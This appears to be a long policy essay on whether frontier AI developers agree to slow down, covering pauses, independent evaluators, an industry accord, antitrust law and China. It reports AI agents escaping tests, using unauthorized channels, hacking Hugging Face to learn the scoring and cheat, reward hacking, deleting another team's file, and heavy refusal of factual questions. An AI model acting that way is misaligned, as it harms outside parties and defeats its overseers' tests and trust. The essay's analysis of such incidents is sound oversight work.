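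The commentary's criticism of Pachocki's remedy is stronger. He wants to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, which the writer describes as using something nobody understands to solve the problem of not understanding it. People can check some results, such as a new drug found by AI, without understanding the system that produced them, but they would have more trouble checking a claim that a model will remain trustworthy in situations nobody has tried.

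Huxiu also published a political objection that supporters of any global limit would have to answer. The writer argues that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and that international standards would write the leading countries' advantage into law. The writer thinks China should instead keep its own pace and treat safety as a capability to develop. Amodei gives people who hold this view reason to be suspicious. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that restrict its access to advanced chips, and he presents pacing as a way to gain time without losing America's lead.

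Official opinion may be closer to the American developers' than that commentary suggests. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance. It said frontier models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control, and warned that an intelligence explosion might threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, a research organization, rated this the strongest such warning from a publication of that standing. The danger it describes closely resembles the one in the July statement, so the fear is harder to dismiss as an American commercial strategy.

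The essay is still poor evidence of what Chinese developers think. A party journal can show officials which worries are acceptable to discuss without changing what engineers believe or how companies behave. But if those worries shape policy, the government could require Chinese developers to slow down whether or not they agree.

### A partly shared diagnosis

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI clearly agree that a serious danger exists, which is the first level of convergence, and so do senior researchers at Meta. They have only partly reached the second level, agreement on what the danger is. OpenAI and Anthropic are closest. Both worry that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand and control it, and both have described how their own methods might fail. Musk's three words and Hassabis's two sentences are compatible with that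 diagnosis but also with several others.

Even OpenAI and Anthropic differ about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's Amodei wants a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wrote in September that companies should pursue self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". OpenAI's Pachocki regards it as the natural result of continued progress. He wants to keep people involved as it happens, and to slow down when confidence in safety falls behind. They also have different reasons for not stopping. Pachocki's best argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend them against dangerous AI. Amodei puts more weight on authoritarian states and on the benefits people would lose.

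The three proposed limits would therefore differ in which systems they hold back. In the table, "yes" means that the limit alone would hold the system back.

| Hypothetical system | Amodei's speed limit | Pachocki's monitoring milestone | Altman and Brockman's limit relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves itself very fast, is easy to monitor and is only slightly smarter than people | Yes | No | No |
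| Improves slowly, but people can't follow its reasoning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Improves slowly and is easy to monitor, but is far smarter than anyone | No | No | Yes |

Each company would probably combine its limit with other safeguards. Amodei's principles of testing and auditing, for example, might stop the second system. But if Anthropic and OpenAI each had to choose a single limit, they could reasonably choose different ones, and each might consider the other's inadequate.

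Cases like these could help show whether developers share a diagnosis. An outside body could write ten of them and ask each company, separately and in advance, which systems it would hold back. Two companies answering at random would have only about a 1% chance of agreeing on nine or more. The cases would have to set one danger against another, as the table does, because two companies that were merely nervous could otherwise match by answering "yes" every time.

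Common measurements would be another sign of agreement. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic, Google and others to publish perplexity scores or explain why perplexity is a poor measure. He writes that Anthropic has said it prefers tests of what models can do but has not named a specific alternative. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing data on how fast their models improve while disagreeing about how to measure it and when to slow down. Companies can agree on the dangers and still prefer different measures, but they should be able to explain what each measure misses.

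The best test of how far the developers agree may be what would persuade them to speed up again. Suppose OpenAI found a way to monitor its models that outside experts considered reliable. Pachocki's condition for passing a limit might then be met, but Altman and Brockman might still object that the next model was too far beyond human understanding. Amodei might accept the model but insist on waiting before using it to help build another. If the companies could agree beforehand which of these objections should prevail, their agreement would go well beyond the need to slow down.

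## What developers did when the danger became visible

Sutskever predicted that AI companies would change their behavior once AI felt powerful to the people building it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. Both companies interrupted some of their work, and Anthropic's interruptions grew from three days in February to at least six weeks in November. But AI was speeding up Anthropic's research over the same months, probably by more than the interruptions slowed it.

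### The restricted release of Mythos

Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and earns a reward for success. It can therefore learn to earn the reward without doing the task. In February, Anthropic saw signs of this in a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which addressed notes to a reviewer in tasks that had no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company discarded three days of training and resumed from a point before the model had learned these habits.

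Mythos Preview was also unusually good at hacking. In April Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, in a program called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. The organizations found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to EM360Tech. Anthropic warned that other companies could have similarly capable models within six to twelve months.

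That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused work on most new features. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that models practice on, for about a month. Staff had been producing new environments faster than the company could check them, and more than 10% had problems such as loopholes or broken tasks.

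In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with filters that block prohibited cyber requests. The restriction had delayed general sales of its most capable product by about two months. The Next Web pointed out that the release came days before Anthropic filed to sell shares. The timing doesn't prove that the share sale prompted the release, since Anthropic had said it wanted to release these abilities more widely once it had stronger safeguards. US officials soon became concerned about a published technique for getting around the filters, though Anthropic said the technique produced only minor, known vulnerabilities.

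By September OpenAI was also releasing some models to selected partners first, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic or drawn the same conclusion from its own models. On 7 August it had determined that its next model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability. That was four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, so the restriction gave defenders a fairly short head start.

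### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models by having tens of thousands of AI agents work separately. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorized way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat. Their written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it might help the group. A few agents refused. Fortune (2026) reported that the models also hacked four other services.

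Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. They focused on one week in July and did not examine how the company handled the incident, so the evidence about its response comes from OpenAI itself.

OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it missed early signs. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the unauthorized channel. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff closed some gaps and the tests resumed, but the leaders of that response did not know how significant the communication was. Within a week the agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to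 Hugging Face the next day, about eight weeks after the first sighting.

OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these tests. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Sutskever's mechanism works only if warnings reach the people who can act on them. Some OpenAI staff saw a warning in May, but it did not reach those who could have stopped the tests. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem. Its monitors flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use. Neither company blames competition for these mistakes. But a company that creates training tasks faster than it can check them, as Anthropic did, is more likely to overlook a warning that its own staff would take seriously.

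### The pauses in August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two steps that slowed the company's training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold to wait for more evidence of alignment from smaller experiments. It did not set a date for starting the run or say how much evidence would be enough, and the run was still on hold on 26 August.

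In addition to the two-week pause, OpenAI introduced ongoing monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it covers. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but in September it released GPT-6 Astra, the model whose hacking ability had worried it a month earlier.

After OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar behavior. Nine days later it reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, had gained access to real computer systems. This is the best example so far of the mechanism Sutskever described, because one company's bad news led a rival to look for the same problem and publish what it found. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of its tests.

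Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic and OpenAI installed similar safeguards. Anthropic's new software blocks an agent that tries to escape a test and alerts a person. OpenAI's system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes.

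Anthropic also investigated the cause by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments where it could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Rivals can use this finding to improve their own training, and Sutskever had predicted that worried companies would share such information.

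*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, as of early September, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed a pause. Nolan thought each company was trying to look more attentive to safety than the other without slowing so much that it lost customers. If so, competition encouraged short pauses but discouraged long ones. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed more than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

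### Delays that no accident forced

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next models in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the models' weights from theft and to improve their alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay. This was an improvement on August, when both companies paused only after their agents had attacked someone.

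Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and some launches have slipped. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was moving more than 100 additional people to safety and security work, including several of its most senior leaders of capabilities research. These moves take people away from making the next model stronger.

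Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would give up about half of that lead. Anthropic can probably afford the delay. If the next model would have raised sales by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion in lost sales at Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, or 2% of what it raised by selling shares in November. Anthropic may recover some of the lost time, because its researchers can keep improving their methods while pretraining is delayed.

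The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones sets research back much less, because researchers still have the previous model. If the old model lets them work at twice their unaided speed and the new one at 2.2 times, they lose a little over one day of work at the new speed. If the new model would let them work at four times their unaided speed, they lose a full week. The loss therefore grows with the size of the improvement from one model to the next.

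OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is harder to interpret. Nolan wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of about a trillion dollars. By postponing its sale, OpenAI gave up, at least for a time, the chance to raise a sum like Anthropic's $81.3 billion. But a company can postpone a sale in hope of a better price, and staying private doesn't slow research by itself. The decision would be better evidence of caution if OpenAI showed that it had used the freedom of staying private to delay a model.

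### What did not slow

While Anthropic was pausing parts of its work, METR was measuring the pace of the rest. Its staff spent eleven weeks with the company, from 12 August to 29 October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

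METR's main estimate, from an index that combines many benchmarks, put Anthropic's pace of improvement at 1.9 times what it had been (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

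*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right, progress that is now 1.9 times as fast as before would be only about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Its evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so research that needs judgment may have sped up less.

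The table shows how long a company would have to pause each year to cancel out the acceleration, assuming all progress stops during the pause.

| Pace compared with the earlier rate | Weeks of standstill a year needed to return to that rate |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest estimate) | 5 |
| 1.4 times (all developers' models) | 15 |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 25 |
| 2.9 times (highest estimate) | 34 |

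A six-week delay would offset the speedup only at the lowest estimate. At the main estimate, a company that made no progress for six weeks a year would still advance about 1.7 times as fast as before. The effect of Anthropic's delay should be smaller, because it postpones only one stage of training while other research continues.

The acceleration surprised people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. This supports Sutskever's view that even experts have trouble imagining what AI will soon be able to do. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the companies had been warning of it for months.

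METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals therefore still can't see that evidence and have to rely on METR's account of part of the danger.

METR also questioned whether Anthropic had recognized the danger promptly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November Cotra wrote that Anthropic also seemed to have passed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research, and the company has since said that it meets that threshold. Its policy on competitors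 therefore now applies, but still doesn't require a delay in a close race against a careless rival.

Product releases did not slow noticeably either. After the four leaders endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and then Claude Fable 5.2. Between 10 and 18 November, Google released three Gemini 4 models and OpenAI released two versions of GPT-6.2, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Companies may have trained some of these models before September, so the releases are weak evidence about the pace of training, but they show that the endorsements did not stop the usual rush to match rivals' products. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

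### How often agents cheat

If developers had all learned the same lesson from the summer's incidents, their agents should now behave similarly. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched a public tracker on 1 December that includes a test of whether agents cheat. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with its scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that was asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

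The highest score is almost 80 times the lowest. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's site and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
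| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had public incidents and disclosed pauses. This fits the idea that developers learn from their own accidents. OpenAI responded to the July incident partly by training models to stop safely when a task is impossible, which should reduce cheating. But Anthropic was already working on the problem before its incidents, so some of the gap between these companies and their rivals probably existed before the summer. Comparing each company's models from before and after July on the same test would help separate the two explanations.

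A single score per company would be misleading. Google's three models in the table average about 30%, but none of them scores close to that. The Flash model is from Google's faster, cheaper line and belongs to an older generation than the other two. Google may have improved its training since then, or it may put more work into the behavior of its most expensive models. Either way, a customer can't assume that a developer takes the same care with all its models.

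A low score is also limited evidence, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would at work. The agents in the July incident reasoned at length about how OpenAI would score them. Even so, the gap between 0.8% and 50.9% makes it hard to argue that frontier developers have reached similar results on safety, whatever their frameworks have in common.

### How large a sacrifice would settle it

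Seeing dangerous behavior changed what OpenAI and Anthropic did. Their responses became longer and more expensive as the evidence accumulated, and by November Anthropic was acting before an accident instead of after one. This supports Sutskever's prediction for the two companies with the most direct experience of the danger, but supports it less for the industry as a whole. The responses have probably not kept up with the acceleration.

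The sacrifices so far are also small enough to have other explanations. A six-week delay could improve a company's reputation, reassure regulators or give engineers time to fix a training run that wasn't ready. A delay longer than the company's lead would be more convincing evidence of concern about the danger, because few companies would fall behind and lose customers just for publicity. If Anthropic is three months ahead and waits six, a rival should have the better model for about three months, and some customers will leave.

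If Anthropic still has doubts about its safeguards in January and a rival releases a clearly stronger model, it will have to decide whether to keep delaying its training run. Waiting several more months would be strong evidence that concern about safety can outweigh competition, provided outside evaluators confirmed that the run was otherwise ready to start. Starting on schedule would prove much less, because Anthropic might have finished the extra work on its safeguards.

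Anthropic's founders feared advanced AI from the start, so a smaller sacrifice by a less worried company would be stronger evidence that rivals are converging. If Meta or SpaceXAI held back a finished model for two months because of an incident at another company, that would support Sutskever's prediction much more than another delay at Anthropic would.

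## Whether rivals can hold one another to a limit

In 2026 each company made its own decisions to delay and could have reversed them without the others' agreement. A shared limit would be more likely to last, because a careful company would no longer have to fear falling behind a careless one. But the companies would need a way to check that everyone was keeping to the limit and, if some were tempted to cheat, a penalty. They would also need permission under competition law to make the agreement, and a way to deal with the developers in China.

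### Cooperation so far

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August, including some that favored the rival. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 matched or beat Claude on many alignment tests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some factual accuracy tests, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

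That same summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms that bar competitors from using Claude to build rival products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. Cooperation on safety therefore continued despite the commercial dispute, but only because the company whose model was being tested allowed it. The tested models were also already on sale, so the results came too late to delay their release.

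*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment. The talks began after Hassabis proposed such a body in a July essay and before the September alarm. He wanted the United States to lead it and modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

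FINRA is a private organization, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it. It can fine them or ban them from the industry, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body with the same powers could stop a member from releasing a dangerous model. But if membership were voluntary, a company that expected to fail a test could leave.

In September Musk suggested that developers test one another's models before release, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Rivals have the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look hard for them. They also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, and a company that tests an unreleased model learns what its competitor can do. A neutral body could reduce both problems by choosing the tests and keeping the detailed results to itself.

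### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed a one-page agreement at the White House. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, for what is now SpaceXAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised:

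1. Monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and make sure they do not hack other systems.
2. Empower an internal team to check that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. Have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no fine. The companies had already taken or promised some of the accord's steps (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks treated the work as finished, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution"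 crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Trump also considered a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). By December the companies were dealing with a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. After meeting with it, they accepted the first deadlines, which Stan lists.

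| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Bring in an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls on safety |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that it is complying |

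None of these steps limits how capable a model may be, how much computing power a company may use to train it, or how soon a company may use it to build the next one. A company could meet every deadline and still speed up its research. The minimum standards are also internal, so six companies could each adopt different ones.

The second layer depends on executives listening to the internal team. Basu cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the safety team could help if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

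Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology raised a similar problem, telling Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants common measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what testers find. The accord still has some value for a future limit, because companies that already have auditors could ask them to check compliance with that limit.

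### What the evaluators at Anthropic can see

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires, so its case is the best evidence on whether outsiders can check a developer. It has expanded METR's access in stages. For a pilot review in 2025, METR relied on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with important employees. The reviewers still depended heavily on Anthropic to decide what to show them.

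METR was willing to criticize the company even on those terms. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on how people used its models, but METR thought the results revealed little about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

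In October Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require them to remove some sensitive information, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and disclosed early talks with Hugging Face.

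METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic tested the arrangement. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted heavily and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check METR's interpretation of it, which matters because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

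A rival may not need that evidence. To keep to a shared limit, Tarn has to know whether Halden is complying, but not how Halden trains its models. An evaluator can answer "Did Halden wait 60 days before using its new model for research?" without revealing secrets. Whether Halden's research is accelerating dangerously is a matter of judgment, so Tarn would want to see the evidence behind the answer. Limits with simple conditions are therefore easier for rivals to verify, even if the conditions only roughly match the danger.

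The writer SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can do even this, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR's criticism in May shows that these ties have not kept it quiet, but not what it would do if its findings could prevent a major Anthropic release.

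Accenture has far more staff but a different conflict of interest. It earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it may not want to upset a major supplier. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

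### How reliable evaluators need to be

If developers are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to slow down if its rivals do, even a mediocre evaluator could help. With the payoffs used earlier, Halden slows once it thinks Tarn is more likely than not to slow too. Suppose Halden initially puts the chance of that at 40%, and an evaluator inside Tarn then reports that Tarn is keeping to the limit. The evaluator never accuses an honest company but sometimes misses cheating.

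| Chance that the evaluator misses cheating | Halden's new estimate that Tarn is complying | What Halden does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | Slows |
| 30% | 69% | Slows |
| 80% | 45% | Races |

The report persuades Halden as long as the evaluator misses less than two-thirds of cheating. But if Halden believes the evaluator is loyal to Tarn, it will assume the evaluator misses a much larger share. The evaluator's independence therefore matters even if its staff are honest, because a rival has to believe them.

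In a prisoner's dilemma, where each company gains by racing whatever the other does, verification has to come with a penalty. If cheating is worth $2 billion to Tarn and the evaluator catches 70% of cheating, the penalty has to exceed about $2.9 billion. That is almost 3,000 times the maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53. The penalty could also be a ban on releasing the model. The more valuable the model, the more the company would lose, and a court would not have to put a price on the danger.

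### Competition law

A developer that wants a common limit also has to avoid forming an illegal cartel. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that restrict output. If Halden and Tarn agreed to hold back their next models for six months, customers would have to keep buying the old ones, which a cartel might also want.

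A safety motive may not protect an agreement among rivals from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had chosen competition as the general rule, and a profession could not exempt itself by deciding that competition was unsafe. A court might treat an agreement to slow AI development differently from a ban on bidding for engineering work, but a company's lawyers would have reason to worry.

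Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Both can be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies do together.

| What Halden does | Legal position |
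|---|---|
| Delays its own model | It needs no permission |
| Publishes a safety technique | It needs no permission |
| Tells Tarn about a threat | This is usually defensible, and the Banks–Schiff bill would give clearer protection |
| Agrees with Tarn to delay both companies' models | This is risky without an exemption |
| Waits because a law requires every developer to wait | It has made no agreement with a rival |

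The bill by Senators Banks and Schiff would help companies share warnings, such as about an agent's new method of escaping a test, but an agreement on pace would probably need a separate antitrust exemption. Congress could reduce the risk of a cartel by making that exemption temporary, keeping prices out of the discussions and requiring officials to attend. A limit on pace set by law would avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

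### Turning promises into duties

Some voluntary practices have already become law. In its 2026 policy proposals, Anthropic notes that California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards. It wants Congress to also require regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator. The table compares these laws with the main proposals.

| Measure | Status | What it would change | Does it limit pace? |
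|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Enacted | Developers must publish safety frameworks and system cards | No |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Developers would have to embed outside evaluators | No |
| Banks–Schiff bill | Senate bill | Developers could share information about threats more freely | No |
| Anthropic's federal framework | Company proposal | Developers would also have to publish risk reports and hire evaluators | No |
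| Amodei's November principles | Outline for legislation | Developers would face a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, among other duties | Yes |

OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, so the two leading developers both support compulsory outside evaluators. The bill would also answer Gyges's objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, because Anthropic would need a legal reason to end access required by law.

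Compulsory evaluation also changes the incentives of less worried companies. Under a voluntary system, a developer with something to hide can refuse inspection. Anthropic would then face embarrassment and a competitive disadvantage for publishing its problems, while the other company appeared to have none. If every developer must be evaluated, customers and regulators can compare the results.

A law on the pace of AI development will be much harder to pass. On the morning of the accord, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, and Rugaber and colleagues reported that he rejected calls for guardrails. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which should help supporters of regulation, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. A U.S. law would also have little direct effect on developers in China.

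### The lead over China

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. The research group Epoch AI compares models on a combined index of benchmarks. By that measure, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the start of 2026. The table shows what a seven-month lead would allow if Chinese developers kept up the pace both countries had before the slowdown.

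| American pace after the slowdown | Time until China draws level | Total delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 7 months | 7 months |
| Half speed | 14 months | 7 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 28 months | 7 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but gains no more time in total. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so a seven-month lead would fall five to seventeen months short. Epoch AI's average covers a period before AI began to speed up research sharply, so it may not describe the gap at the end of 2026.

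The constraint may be looser than this arithmetic implies. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real edge is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. More computing power lets a country run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, so Parrack expects the advantage to matter more as AI does more of the research. It also lets a country use more AI workers in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces.

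Suppose the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power. With nine times China's computing power, the United States could do research three times as fast, so it could slow to a third of its full speed without losing ground. If export controls failed and China doubled its computing power as a result, the United States could slow only to about 47% of its full speed.

Parrack also considers a case in which China pools its computers and the United States does not. If five American developers shared their country's computing power equally, each would have only 1.8 times China's pooled total and could slow by about a quarter before China began to catch up. Rivalry between American companies therefore uses up much of the advantage that would allow them to slow down. A joint American project would keep that advantage but would concentrate power.

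It is also unclear how much a lead is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities count, for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Manufacturing, energy, alliances and the speed at which people adopt AI matter too. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

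That last objection is the most serious for Amodei, who argues for pacing because developers might lose control. If they can't yet control such a system, being first to build it is worth much less. But the constraint remains, because a government that expects to control its AI will still fear a rival's lead and may therefore refuse to slow down.

### Talks with China

An agreement with China would remove the constraint, at least for as long as both sides kept it. ABC News describes the ladder of possible agreements that Amodei set out in September:

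- Ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks this is the most feasible.
- Test models for cyber and biological risks before release, possibly through a global standards body.
- Set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which would be harder still.

He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. He writes that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. The speed limit would be harder to verify, though. Satellites could photograph missile silos, but a computer running a secret AI experiment looks much like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would probably need access to the data centers or to records from the chips.

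The American and Chinese governments have taken only small steps. When President Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to establish a channel for handling AI incidents. It could matter a great deal if an American company's agents accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital, because American officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel would be used only after an incident, and it does not slow AI development in either country.

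Trump showed little interest in going further. Rugaber and colleagues report that a few days later he asked, "Why would I want to do anything?", given that the United States was leading. Suspicion is strong in China too. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

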